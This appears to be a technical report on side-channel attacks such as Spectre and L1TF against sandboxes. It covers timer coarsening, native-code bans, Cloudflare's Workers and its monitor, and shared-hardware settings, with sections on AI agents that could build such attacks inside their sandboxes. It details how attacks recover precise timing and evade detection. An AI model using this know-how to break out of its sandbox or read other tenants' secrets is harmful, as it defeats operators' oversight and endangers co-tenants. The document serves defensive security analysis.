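n = (z₁ + z₂)² (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

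Here z₁ and z₂ express how much error the attacker will tolerate. Setting both to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 5% chance of missing a real one. The attacker then needs about 37,000 measurements of each kind, and would expect roughly 10 ticks for hits and 31 for misses. An attacker who already knew both tick rates exactly could skip the comparison group and would need only about 17,000 measurements.

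The calculation assumes that the secret stays the same throughout, that the measurements are independent, that nothing else delays the program, and that reading the clock takes no time. The last assumption favors the attacker. If reading the clock adds 100 nanoseconds to every measurement, more ticks fall in the overhead and n rises to about 104,000.

Jitter barely changes the result. It moves the ticks at random but leaves the same number per second, so the attacker can still count them. It does keep the attacker from lining up with the ticks, but the calculation already assumes that the attacker can't do this.

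The cost grows in proportion to the interval between ticks:

| Interval between ticks | Measurements of each kind |
|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 1,900 |
| 100 microseconds | 37,000 |
| 1 millisecond | 370,000 |
| 100 milliseconds | 37 million |

Making a clock coarser gives the defender little protection for the inconvenience it causes. A clock that is ten times coarser multiplies the attacker's work only by ten, and it hinders every legitimate program that needs to measure time. Cloudflare's *Security model* compares slowing an attack with encryption, which an attacker could also break given enough time, but encryption scales much better because every bit added to the key doubles the attacker's work.

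Measured attacks are fairly consistent with this. In 2021, researchers tested a Spectre attack on Cloudflare's software over a local network. It needed 250,000 repetitions per bit and leaked 120 bits per hour, so each repetition took 120 microseconds. At that rate, the 37,000 repetitions in the example would take about four and a half seconds for each bit, and a 256-bit key would take about 19 minutes.

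Röttger and Janc (2021), two security engineers at Google, built several Spectre demonstrations for Chrome. One leaked 8 kilobytes per second using a clock with 5-microsecond steps. Another leaked 60 bytes per second using clocks with steps of 1 millisecond or more. The second program's clock was at least 200 times coarser and its leak about 130 times slower, though the programs also differed in design and the faster one was less stable. Even at 60 bytes per second, leaking a 32-byte key takes about half a second. Röttger and Janc reached these speeds by enlarging the timing difference after a single read of the secret. The calculation covers only plain repetition, so it overstates the work for an attacker who can do this.

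Simply repeating a test can also fail completely. In *Hacky Racers*, Xiao and Ainsworth (2022) timed many rounds of a Flush+Reload test as one block. The time saved in one step of each round was lost in another, so the total was the same whatever the secret was. A difference appeared only after they changed the test's design.

Coarsening timers helps most when the secret appears only once. The signing program that Zhao and colleagues attacked on Google's cloud uses a new random number for every signature and spends about five microseconds on each bit, so an attacker can't measure the same bit 37,000 times. Amplifying the timing difference doesn't help much either, because a delay that shows up on a 100-microsecond clock takes at least about 100 microseconds to produce, and the program would process some 20 more bits in that time. An attacker eavesdropping on a language model's answer also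 gets only one measurement per token, so both attacks need a more precise clock.

### Getting the time without a clock

Programs can often find a substitute for a precise timer. In 2016, Kohlbrenner and Shacham raised the effective resolution of degraded browser clocks a hundredfold and presented several ways for JavaScript to time events without reading a clock. In 2017, Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues tested the main browsers of the time in *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them*.

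| Browser | Official clock | Clock recovered from it | Smallest difference detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 5 microseconds | 500 nanoseconds | 2 nanoseconds |
| Chrome | 5 microseconds | 500 nanoseconds | 15 nanoseconds |
| Edge | 1 microsecond | 350 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds |
| Tor | 100 milliseconds | 15 microseconds | 2 nanoseconds |

The last column matters most for a cache attack, because the attacker only needs to know whether an access was fast or slow, not how long it took. A gap of 56 nanoseconds between hit and miss is well above every figure in that column. Tor, a browser designed for anonymity, had by far the coarsest official clock but was no better protected than the others by this measure.

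Memory shared between threads, then an experimental browser feature, could serve as a timer with a resolution of 2 nanoseconds in Firefox and 15 in Chrome. Schwarz and colleagues used it to receive data from a program inside a virtual machine that had no network connection. A web page open on the same computer received 11 bits per second. It received a 3-kilobyte file without errors, which at that rate would have taken a little over half an hour. This was a covert channel, in which the sender cooperates, so the result is better evidence of the timer's quality than of the risk of theft.

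The same study offers some support for jitter. Fuzzyfox, an experimental version of Firefox, adds jitter to the official clock and to indirect sources of time, and aims to limit them all to a resolution of 100 milliseconds. It defeated both methods used to produce the table. However, Schwarz and colleagues found an indirect source with a resolution of 760 microseconds, and shared memory still gave 2 nanoseconds. The jitter worked where Fuzzyfox applied it, but a defender has to find every browser feature that can reveal time, including those nobody has yet thought of using.

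Browser makers could respond by removing such features, as they did with shared memory in 2018. Xiao and Ainsworth showed the limits of that approach with a method that needs only one thread, ordinary arithmetic and memory reads, and a coarse clock. It relies on modern processors working on several independent instructions of one program at once, which no sandbox can prevent without making the processor much slower. The method could distinguish operations whose durations differed by 1 to 6 cycles, or 0.5 to 3 nanoseconds on their machine. Combined with a Spectre attack in Chrome, it leaked 4.3 kilobits per second with just over 88% of the bits correct. By the capacity formula for noisy channels, that is about 2 kilobits per second of usable data.

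*Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (Shusterman, Agarwal and Genkin, 2021) describes a series of browser cache attacks, each needing fewer JavaScript features than the one before. The last uses only a page's layout and styling, so it works even with scripts blocked. These attacks identify which website a person is visiting, and work on Intel, AMD, Samsung and Apple processors. Recognising a website takes much less detail than reading a key, so the result doesn't mean that a web page without scripts could steal a key.

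### A platform where time stands still

Cloudflare's Workers service, which runs small JavaScript programs for many customers inside one shared process, restricts timing more than any browser does. According to Cloudflare's *Performance and timers*, its clocks advance only after a program has sent or received something, so a program that reads the time, computes for a second and reads it again gets the same value. The service also forbids threads, shared memory and native code. A browser could not adopt these rules now without breaking existing websites, but Workers had them from the start.

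Cloudflare accepts that an inaccurate clock only slows an attack down. It planned to make attacks take hours or weeks, so that monitoring could detect them and daily restarts could interrupt them. The attack described in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) seemed slow enough for this plan to work. At 120 bits per hour, it would take more than two hours to leak a 256-bit key. Cloudflare added a monitor that looks for the unusual processor activity of a Spectre attack and moves each suspicious program into its own process.

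Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, broke this defence on Cloudflare's live servers. A program that is allowed to contact other computers can get the time from one of them. With a server about 1,200 kilometres away, a true delay of 100 microseconds produced a median reading of 132 microseconds, and the readings varied so much (a standard deviation of 168 microseconds) that a single one was nearly useless. The researchers therefore enlarged the difference between a hit and a miss to around a millisecond. They leaked up to 12 bits per second at 99.16% accuracy, which is 360 times the earlier rate and fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 21 seconds. They also read a login token from another program on the same machine.

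The best remote clock ran in a Cloudflare container, a product that lets paying customers run native code. The researchers placed a container on the same machine as the attacking program, where it could read the processor's cycle counter and pass on the result. The rules for Workers did not cover containers, which made the frozen clock much less useful as a defence.

Conditions were favourable to the attack. Some of the researchers work at Cloudflare, the victim was their own program, and they took the main measurements at night on a chosen machine that was 10% to 25% busy. An early stage of the attack succeeded less often as the load rose, but an outside attacker could avoid high load by picking a data centre where it is night. The monitor didn't help because it moved a suspicious program only after it had finished, and the attacking program could keep running for more than 20 hours.

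Schwarzl and Pedersen say in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that the research dates from 2024 and early 2025. They report that Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it. Cloudflare's documentation still says the company has not managed to build a remote timing attack that works in production, which is no longer true. The main fixes limit what a program can reach in memory but leave the remote clock available. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that nobody can prevent remote timing as long as a program can connect to outside computers. Chrome's engineers had reached a similar view of software defences in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) and moved to separate processes instead.

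### What a coarse clock does to an agent

A coarse clock hinders an agent most while its attack is still broken. Once the attack is correct, extra repetitions only take more machine time. Before that, the agent has to find its mistakes from the measurements, and a faulty attack looks the same as a working one repeated too few times. In the worked example, an agent that tried 1,000 repetitions would expect 0.27 ticks for hits and 0.83 for misses. It would see no ticks in 77% of runs on hits and 43% of runs on misses. With a precise clock, it would have seen the difference on the first attempt.

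The agents in uGen already tended to blame noise or the processor's defences for faults in their own code, and a coarse clock would make that explanation correct more often. It would also encourage the opposite mistake of treating two or three stray ticks as a signal. An agent could avoid both mistakes by using elementary statistics to work out the required sample size beforehand. The failures in uGen and ProcReverser suggest that agents don't reliably do such checks unless something forces them to.

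Some indirect evidence suggests that worse measurements hurt agents. uGen succeeded far less often when Dipta and colleagues took away its tools for examining the hardware. But the attack programs could still read a precise timer, and even the slower-ticking counter on uGen's Arm processor was fine enough to separate a hit from a miss. Neither uGen nor ProcReverser varied access to a timer while keeping the agent the same, so their results don't show the effect of a coarse clock. A simple experiment could measure it by running one agent against one leaky victim on one processor, with a clock that ticks every few nanoseconds, every 5 microseconds, every millisecond or not at all.

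How much removing precise timers helps probably depends on whether the agent can develop its attack outside the sandbox. A person who uses an agent to attack a browser or a cloud service can let it develop the attack on a machine with a precise clock, then move the finished program into the sandbox. Such programs can work on machines other than the one they were developed on. Xiao and Ainsworth's code ran without changes on every Intel machine they tried, and Schwarzl and colleagues note that Cloudflare's servers are so alike that an attack tuned on one is likely to work on another. Restricting the clock should hold back an agent confined to the sandbox much more, though it may have learned the published ways around the restriction from its training data.

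Precise timers are hardest to remove from the sandboxes where agents write software, because coding agents need to compile and run native programs. Cloudflare points out that an operator can switch off the x86 instruction that reads the cycle counter, but that many ordinary programs use it to tell the time and would break. Even without that instruction, a program can build a timer from threads that share memory. Schwarz and colleagues tested such a timer in a browser and found it accurate to 2 nanoseconds. Forbidding threads as well would cripple many of the compilers and test suites that coding agents use.

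If the agent's own tools report how long each command took, they also give it a timer outside the sandbox, perhaps accurate to a few milliseconds. That is coarse, but Röttger and Janc's slowest demonstration worked with a clock of 1 millisecond or worse. An operator who wants to deny the agent a timer has to consider these reports, the network and any neighbouring service the agent can call. This is feasible for a sandbox that runs only short scripts on a single thread with no outside connections, but few coding agents could do their work under those limits.

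## How much does forbidding native code help?

Forbidding native code denies an attacker the instructions that most published attacks use, and it slows many of the attacks that remain. It gives little protection when the attacker's program runs in the same process as the secret, because JavaScript alone can then read it. The ban also rules out much of what coding agents do.

### Four levels of access

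An agent's access can range from a short list of tools to a whole computer.

| Access | Control over instructions | Control over memory layout | Control over timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool calls | Chooses inputs only | None | Can time the tools' replies, at best |
| Interpreter without native extensions | Indirect, since the interpreter runs its own code for every step | Very little | Any clock the interpreter offers |
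| JavaScript or WebAssembly through a JIT compiler | Can influence the native code but not dictate it | Addresses are hidden, but relative positions are often predictable | Any clock the sandbox offers, or a substitute |
| Shell with a compiler | Nearly complete, including instructions that evict cache lines | Chooses its own addresses, but does not see physical ones | The processor's cycle counter, unless the operator has switched it off |

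An agent with fixed tool calls can only use functions that the operator has written, such as a document search. Even this is not perfectly safe, since the NetSpectre attack read a machine's memory just by sending it requests. *Dynamic Process Isolation* lists that attack at 7.5 bytes per hour, so reading a 32-byte key would take more than four hours. The attack also works only if the program answering the requests happens to contain suitable code.

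An interpreter runs the agent's programs using its own machine code, so the agent can't issue an instruction that evicts a cache line. The interpreter also makes many memory accesses, which hide the one that matters. *Spectre is here to stay* nevertheless lists an interpreter's main loop among the features that Spectre can exploit, though it reports that simpler targets were easier.

An operator can't tell from a language's name how much access an agent has. Standard Python includes a module that calls native code, and another implementation, GraalPy, has a JIT compiler. If the agent can load that module or start other programs, it can effectively run native code.

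A JIT compiler translates the agent's program into native code but chooses the instructions itself. WebAssembly, a compact format that languages such as C can compile to, usually runs this way too. An attacker can learn what the compiler tends to produce and write JavaScript that compiles to useful instructions.

Many coding agents have a shell and a compiler to build and test the software they write. The agents in uGen and ProcReverser could also compile and run native programs, so those results show what agents can do with the most access. Nobody appears to have published the same tests with an agent confined to an interpreter or a JIT compiler.

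### Why a language's checks don't stop Spectre

Each process, or running program, has its own address space, the set of memory addresses it can use, and the processor normally stops it from reading outside that space. Some platforms run programs from several owners in one process, because separate processes use more memory and take time to start. The language then has to keep the programs apart. JavaScript, for instance, doesn't let a program name an arbitrary address, and it checks that every array index is within the array.

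Spectre gets past these checks because the processor can predict that a check will pass and execute the code after it before the result is known. An attacker who targets another process has to find a vulnerable check in the victim's code, but an attacker in the same process can write one into their own program and aim it at the victim's memory. The victim doesn't have to use the secret while the attack runs. Constant-time code no longer helps, because the attacker can read the stored key directly.

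*Spectre is here to stay*, a paper by Google engineers who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, concluded that on most processors of the time, an attacker could build a "universal read gadget" in most languages that offer a timer. This function takes any address in the process and returns the data stored there, one bit at a time. The program containing it breaks none of the language's rules. The engineers built working examples in JavaScript and WebAssembly.

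Their argument starts from the fact that an optimisation makes a processor faster in some internal states than in others, even when those states otherwise look identical to a program. A program that can measure time, even coarsely, can therefore tell them apart. A language's rules define only a program's results, so they don't protect information that leaks through its speed.

The team first tried to repair the compiler. One defence, masking, replaces a branch with arithmetic. Suppose a program asks for entry i of an array, and let c be 1 if i is out of bounds and 0 if it is not. The compiler replaces the index with

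i × (1 − c).

Masking changes an index of 5,000 into an array of ten entries to 0, even if the processor has wrongly guessed that the bounds check will pass. The engineers proved that a general form of masking works against Spectre-v1 in a simplified model of a processor. They also measured how much several defences slowed down Octane, a JavaScript benchmark.

| Defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch | 2.8 times |
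| Stop the processor predicting indirect jumps | 1.52 times |
| Mask array indexes | 10% |
| Mask every memory read that follows a check | 19% |

The defence was incomplete, so a slowdown of 10% or 19% may not be acceptable. It did not stop a variant in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, then continues with the outdated value. The engineers wrote that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". The partial defences were also fragile. One V8 engineer accidentally removed some of them by adding an optimisation.

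Chrome shipped some of these defences in versions 64 to 67. Its developers then moved to site isolation, which puts code from different websites into separate processes. A hostile page may still be able to read everything in its own process, but another site's data should no longer be there. Site isolation relies on the boundary between processes. Spectre attacks have crossed that boundary too, but an attacker then has to defeat the hardware's protections as well as the language's.

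### How much slower an attack becomes

The Google team leaked more than 1,000 bytes per second from a C++ program and more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript. The language accounts for only part of this hundredfold gap, because the C++ program also had a precise timer.

*Dynamic Process Isolation* allows a better comparison, because both versions of its attack used heavy repetition to produce a large time difference. Leaking one bit took 2.5 seconds in native code and about 30 seconds in JavaScript, or 12 times as long. The researchers say the JavaScript version is slower because it has fewer ways to evict data from the cache and must run for a while before its compiled code becomes stable. They tuned the two versions separately, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

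The rate of 120 bits per hour quoted earlier comes from the JavaScript figure, which was a best-case estimate. The researchers ran the attack on a local copy of Cloudflare's software with one of V8's Spectre defences switched off. They assumed the attacker knew where the secret was and that every attempt worked. In practice, their first version brought the targeted data into the cache in 1% of attempts, and an improved version did so in 54%. Cloudflare's default limit of 50 milliseconds per run would also have stopped the attack.

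An agent would face the same difficulty getting the compiler to produce the right code. uGen's models often put a step in the wrong place even when they controlled the order of the instructions. With a JIT compiler, a correct program can also stop working because the compiler rearranges it or because V8 changes. Schwarzl and colleagues had to design their 2026 attack to survive V8's frequent updates, which suggests that an agent would need more than a published example.

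### Cloudflare's case for sharing a process

Cloudflare's Workers service still uses the kind of shared process that Chrome's developers abandoned. In 2021, a single process could hold several thousand programs from up to 2,000 customers. Each program runs in an isolate, a separate V8 environment with its own area of memory.

The case for this design is mainly economic. Cloudflare wants to run each customer's program close to that customer's users, so every location has to hold many programs. Most of these programs finish in under a millisecond. In a test with typical small programs, giving each one its own process used two to five times as much memory and eight times as much processor time. For one unusually demanding program, it used only 20% to 70% more memory and about 60% more processor time.

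Cloudflare also disputes that separate processes would solve the problem. In its 2021 blog post on *Dynamic Process Isolation*, it says that no complete defence against Spectre is known for processes, containers or virtual machines either. It instead tries to make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile by forbidding native code, restricting clocks and isolating suspicious programs. Cloudflare is right about the other platforms, but a shared process is more exposed because an attacker can supply the vulnerable code as well as the attack, whereas an attacker in another process usually has to find such code in the victim or the operating system.

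Dynamic Process Isolation, the monitor Cloudflare added, relies on Spectre attacks repeating a small piece of code with many branches. The monitor counts the branches a program executes and divides by a measure of how much different code the program runs. If the ratio is too high, the program keeps running in its own process, so a false alarm slows a customer's program somewhat but doesn't break it.

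The processor already counts these events, but reading the counts in the usual way slowed Cloudflare's software by 22% to 33%. A faster method reduced the slowdown to 2%. The attack's ratio was 34 standard deviations above the average for ordinary programs, but some harmless programs also have high ratios, so the researchers had to choose a threshold.

| Threshold, relative to the one chosen | Harmless programs isolated | Extra processor time |
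|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 21.41% | 150% |
| Chosen threshold | 0.61% | 4.3% |
| Double | 0.26% | 1.8% |
| 16 times | None observed | None |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes an isolated program uses eight times its normal processor time and is otherwise typical. It leaves out the 2% for monitoring. Isolating every program would add 700% by the same calculation, so the method saves a great deal of processor time if it catches the attacks.

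In the 2021 tests, the detector caught nearly all the attacks, including 13 standard Spectre examples, 100 randomly chosen variants and the browser attack by Röttger and Janc. One type of Spectre attack fell below the threshold and needed a separate counter. An attacker could also escape detection by slowing the leak to about one bit per hour. A 256-bit key would then take almost 11 days, and Cloudflare's daily restarts would keep interrupting the attack.

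These attacks were a poor test of the monitor against an attacker who knew how it worked. Schwarzl and colleagues kept their attack fast and below the threshold. Their program constantly exchanged messages with its remote clock, and running all that ordinary networking code lowered the ratio. They consider this a fundamental weakness, because an attacker can always choose how much network traffic to produce. The attacking program was limited to JavaScript and WebAssembly and exploited no bug in V8, but it got the time from native code in a container on the same machine. The attack therefore shows that forbidding native code inside a shared process does not by itself make the process safe.

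### Adding a hardware barrier

Cloudflare responded with protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Some processors can assign a numbered key to a region of memory and block threads that don't hold that key. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes using these keys to give each thread only the permissions it needs. The 2021 researchers had rejected this approach as impractical because the processor has only 16 keys and Cloudflare runs thousands of programs in a process.

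About 12 keys are available for isolates. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, a program would hold the wrong key for 11 out of 12 other isolates, so the hardware would block about 92% of attempts to read another customer's memory. With 2,000 customers in a process, the data of about 167 would still be exposed.

Cloudflare therefore combined the keys with another change to V8. V8 now stores most references to memory as distances from a fixed starting point, so a program that misuses one can reach only a limited region. Cloudflare gives different keys to isolates with nearby regions, so the hardware should block a read of a neighbour's memory. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that the change to V8 stops their attack. They warn that V8 hasn't converted all its objects to this format and that other forms of Spectre may still work.

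In effect, Cloudflare now adds a hardware boundary to the language's checks, as Chrome did, but without giving each customer a separate process. This is probably much safer than the 2021 design, but its strength depends on details of V8 that change often. The published test covers only the attack that prompted the fix.

### Running code written by AI agents

The news article *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing* reports that in March 2026 the company publicly released Dynamic Workers, a service that uses isolates to run code written by AI agents. Cloudflare says an isolate starts about 100 times faster than a container and uses 10 to 100 times less memory. Containers can run native code, so they suit a wider range of work. Cloudflare's comparison covers speed and memory use but does not measure resistance to side channels.

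Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* includes an example where the agent's code can use a chat room but not the internet. Blocking the internet removes the most obvious remote clock, though an agent might still be able to time the chat room's replies.

Short time limits would also help. At 12 bits per second, the fastest rate in the 2026 attack, a script limited to one second would leak at most 12 bits, and setting up the attack would probably use up that second. Many agents only need to run a short script once, so an operator could impose such a limit without much inconvenience.

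### When the JIT compiler is the weak point

A JIT compiler can also give attackers openings that ordinary software doesn't. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes the Spectre variant that the group disclosed in September, which exploits the way JIT compilers reuse memory and affects processors from several manufacturers.

A JIT compiler writes native code into memory, runs it, and may later put different code in the same place. The processor ensures that the new code runs, but its branch predictor may still hold the address where the old code began. Suppose the old program began at address 100, and the new one has a safety check at address 96 and the memory read it protects at address 100. An outdated prediction can make the processor jump to address 100 and speculatively perform the read without the check. The processor then discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the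 cache.

VUSec examined three JIT compilers and got furthest with the one in the Linux kernel. That one compiles small filter programs written in cBPF, which applications often use to restrict their own access to the kernel. On recent Intel processors with the normal defences on, VUSec's attack read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second and found the root password hash, a scrambled form of the administrator's password. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), the attack took three to five minutes on a default Ubuntu 24.04 configuration.

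At 8 bytes per second, the attack reads only about 1,400 to 2,400 bytes in that time, and reading 8 gigabytes would take 34 years. VUSec reached the password hash by following the kernel's records from one entry to the next. A second version of the attack worked even with an optional defence for cBPF switched on.

The results for the other two compilers are weaker. VUSec showed that outdated predictions survive in Firefox on Intel processors and estimated that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second, but it did not build a complete attack. A hostile page could target other tabs because, according to VUSec, Firefox has not yet fully deployed site isolation.

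The third compiler belongs to GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages. Its strictest sandbox masks every memory access to protect against Spectre. VUSec found that an outdated prediction could skip the masking, but GraalVM's own background activity erased the prediction before they could use it. They think a better-timed attack might avoid this.

The processor manufacturers told VUSec that their chips can already clear old predictions and that software should use this ability. Linux and Oracle have deployed fixes. Linux now clears the predictions on all cores before it loads a new cBPF program into memory where an earlier one has run, and it tries to avoid reusing such memory because clearing takes time. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), an entry for one of the Linux flaws, dates from July, two months before VUSec's announcement.

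The Linux attack is mainly a concern when an agent has a shell. A program needs a system call to install the filters, and a script in a browser or a Cloudflare isolate can't make one directly. A ban on native code that also blocks such calls would therefore have stopped VUSec's most successful attack. Scripts run through a JIT compiler are more like the Firefox case, where the danger is plausible but nobody has demonstrated a complete theft.

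### What a ban prevents and what it costs

A ban on native code stops an agent from running the kind of program that uGen produced. It removes the instructions for evicting a cache line and reading the cycle counter, which rules out the basic form of Flush+Reload. It also makes developing an attack inside the sandbox harder, because the agent loses direct access to the processor's event counts and most ways of testing one component at a time. These losses could matter a lot to current agents, since uGen worked poorly without its hardware tools.

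Forbidding native code makes Prime+Probe and Spectre harder, but both have worked from JavaScript. Slowing an attack is a weak defence by itself, since a 12-fold slowdown turns a ten-second attack into a two-minute one. An attacker may also develop the program elsewhere and use the agent only to run it. An interpreter without a JIT compiler should offer more protection than JavaScript, though programs would run more slowly, and there is little direct evidence of how much protection it adds.

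How much the ban limits an agent depends on its job. An agent that sorts calendar entries or combines data from several services can do its work in JavaScript. A coding agent that can't run a C compiler can't build or test much of the world's software, and many Python packages for scientific work include native code. Developers can compile some of this software to WebAssembly, but they may have to adapt it first.

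An operator could run short scripts in isolates and let agents run native code only when they need to build software. The two kinds of sandbox should be on separate machines. Otherwise, native code in one could provide a precise clock for a script in the other, as the container did in the Cloudflare attack.

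## Which shared hardware and sandbox settings matter most?

Side-channel risk depends more on which machine and core a sandbox runs on than on the type of sandbox. Containers, gVisor and microVMs isolate programs in software, but by default programs on the same machine still share caches, predictors and execution units. Operators can close some of these channels with settings, and attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show which settings remain effective.

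### What each kind of sandbox separates

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes. All containers on a machine share its kernel. gVisor, a Google project, places a program called a "user-space kernel" between the sandboxed code and the machine's kernel. This program handles most requests itself and passes few on. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, the microVM software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can start one in as little as 125 milliseconds, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. A dedicated machine runs only one customer's programs.

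| Sandbox | What it separates | What neighbours share by default |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes and network settings | Kernel, files cached in memory, cores, all processor caches |
| gVisor | Most kernel functions as well | Host kernel underneath, cores, all processor caches |
| MicroVM | The whole kernel | Hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), cores, all processor caches |
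| Dedicated machine | The processor and memory | Network and remote services |

Sharing a kernel matters because some attacks read kernel memory. VUSec's attack on Linux's JIT compiler, for example, would expose every container's data on the machine. Inside a microVM, the same attack would reach only the microVM's own kernel, and the attacker would need another way into the host.

Containers can also share the physical memory that holds their files. Red Hat's *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026) describes a test of an exploit that corrupts the kernel's in-memory copy of a file. The corruption spread from an ordinary container to another on the same machine, but not from a microVM. Although the exploit was not a side-channel attack, the result shows that containers can share memory pages, which Flush+Reload requires.

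MicroVMs such as Firecracker still share the processor. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) reports that Firecracker does not stop an attack that identifies programs from changes in the processor's clock frequency. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* (Weissman et al., 2023) notes that Firecracker's designers meant it to resist microarchitectural attacks but added no countermeasures beyond configuration advice. In the paper's tests, Firecracker itself gave little protection against Spectre or MDS, a family of Intel flaws that expose data in a core's internal buffers. One Spectre variant worked even with the recommended defences on and each core limited to one program at a time.

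### What the 2026 product comparison covers

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running code written by AI agents. The study excluded microarchitectural side channels and attacks by one customer on another, so it can't show which product resists these attacks best, but some of its measurements are still relevant.

| Product | Type | Host details exposed, out of 28 checks | Age of the isolation software |
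|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 0 | Self-hosted default unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | Unchanged since February 2025 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | Current, since the product is the original project |
| daytona | Container | 10 | Recent version, installed through Docker |

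The details daytona exposed include the host's processor model, kernel version and microcode revision. Microcode is code inside the processor that manufacturers can update to fix some flaws. These details help an attacker work out which Spectre defences the host has. Hiding them probably gives only modest protection, because a program can learn much of the same information from timing experiments, as ProcReverser's agents did.

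Across the five products, delays in adopting new versions ranged from none to more than 471 days. Outsiders could not determine the delay for e2b's hosted service. These figures cover only the isolation software. Many side-channel fixes arrive through the host's kernel or microcode, which the operator has to update separately, so a current copy of gVisor on an outdated host could still leak data.

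### Sharing a core

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets one core run two programs at once. Turning SMT off closes contention channels inside the core and prevents one program from monitoring the core's private caches while another uses them. Disabling SMT does not protect the last-level cache, and a program may still find traces left by earlier programs on the same core.

Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly advise disabling SMT when several customers share a machine. The documentation apparently lacked this advice for a time before the change *docs: Add back guidance to disable SMT* (Manwaring) restored it.

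Disabling SMT halves the number of virtual processors, from 96 to 48 on a machine with 48 cores. Each remaining one runs faster because it no longer shares a core, so the machine loses less than half its capacity, but Flatcar's developers, who make a version of Linux for servers, still warn of a substantial effect on performance. Linux can instead disable SMT only where a known flaw requires it, but this doesn't protect against unreported flaws.

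Core scheduling is a compromise that reduces performance less than disabling SMT. It leaves SMT on but allows two programs to share a core only if they belong to the same customer or are mutually trusted. The host's own code remains exposed, because when one hardware thread switches to the hypervisor, the attacker's program can keep running on the core's other thread. Strict core scheduling pauses the other thread during that time, but this reduces performance considerably more.

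L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), an Intel flaw from 2018, shows how these settings depend on one another. On processors up to the Coffee Lake generation, L1TF lets a virtual machine speculatively read whatever is in the core's first-level cache, including other customers' data. A complete software fix would make virtual machines much slower, so cloud providers instead clear that cache before a virtual machine resumes. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, set out what an attacker can still read under each combination of settings:

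| When the host clears the cache | SMT on | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling, or SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Host's and other customers' data | Host's and other customers' data | Host's and other customers' data |
| Before some returns to the virtual machine | Host's and other customers' data | Host's data | A limited part of the host's data |
| Before every return | Host's and other customers' data | Host's data | Nothing belonging to others |

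Turning SMT off does not protect against this flaw unless the operator also clears the cache, and clearing the cache does not help while other tenants share the core.

### How L1TF Reloaded got through

Google and AWS both appeared to use the combination in the middle of the table, which leaves the host's data exposed. Hertogh and colleagues exploited this with an attack called L1TF Reloaded, although Linux developers had doubted that anyone could do so in practice. The attack makes the hypervisor speculatively load another customer's data into the first-level cache. The attacking virtual machine, still running on the other half of the core, then reads the data through L1TF.

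On Google Cloud, the attack stole a web server's private encryption key in 25 of 28 runs. It took an average of 14.2 hours, including 10.9 hours to find a starting point in memory and 0.4 hours to read the key. It leaked about one byte per second, and only about half the bytes were right the first time. The researchers rented whole machines and attacked only their own virtual machines, but used the providers' normal hardware and software.

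Noise from other virtual machines made little difference. All ten runs succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours, while three other virtual machines put the memory, disk and network under heavy load. Noise was the main obstacle for Zhao and colleagues on Google's cloud, but they were monitoring a cache that every program on the chip uses. L1TF Reloaded reads from a core's private cache, and core scheduling keeps other customers out of that cache while the attack runs. Operators shouldn't rely on a busy machine to protect against attacks within a core.

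The same attack failed to reach customers' data on AWS, although the processor was also from Intel's Skylake generation and the cache and core settings appeared the same. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor could not load it, even speculatively. Hertogh and colleagues could read only information about the host and the existence of the two victims. They did not check every place where customer data might remain, such as input and output buffers. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, AWS's Saidi also states that customers' data was not at risk.

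This is the clearest comparison of a defence on live clouds, and it supports removing secrets from the attacker's reach over measures aimed at a single flaw. Hertogh and colleagues describe the performance overhead of unmapping memory as low, but deciding which data counts as secret is difficult. Google later added a similar protection, called Address Space Isolation, to its vulnerable machines. Linux developers also patched the hypervisor code that the attack used, but similar code is common and existing tools can't reliably find all of it.

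AWS goes further than core scheduling on EC2, its main computing service. According to AWS, most EC2 virtual machines keep the same cores for their whole lifetime, and two customers never use a core at the same time. Virtual machines of the cheapest types may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the processor's state between turns. These guarantees apply only between virtual machines, so an operator who runs a hundred agents in containers inside one large virtual machine has to separate the agents from one another.

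### The last-level cache

Reserving cores does not necessarily reserve the last-level cache, which Zhao and colleagues attacked on Google's cloud. AWS acknowledges that virtual machines of some sizes share parts of it. On a typical AWS machine with two Intel processors, a virtual machine half the largest size fills one processor, so it does not share that processor's last-level cache with anyone. Renting that much capacity closes the channel, but it means paying for many cores that a single agent doesn't need.

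Cache partitioning gives each customer a separate part of the cache, so the victim cannot push out the attacker's data and Prime+Probe fails. Some processors can partition the cache by reserving lines in every set. The operating system can also do it by choosing memory pages so that different customers' data falls into different sets, which is called page colouring.

A server can easily have more sandboxes than cache partitions. The 6-megabyte cache on Yarom and Falkner's desktop has 12 lines per set, so it would divide into at most 12 parts of half a megabyte each. A server with 96 virtual processors that gives two to each sandbox would need 48. Programs also run slower with little cache, so partitioning suits a few large tenants better than hundreds of small ones.

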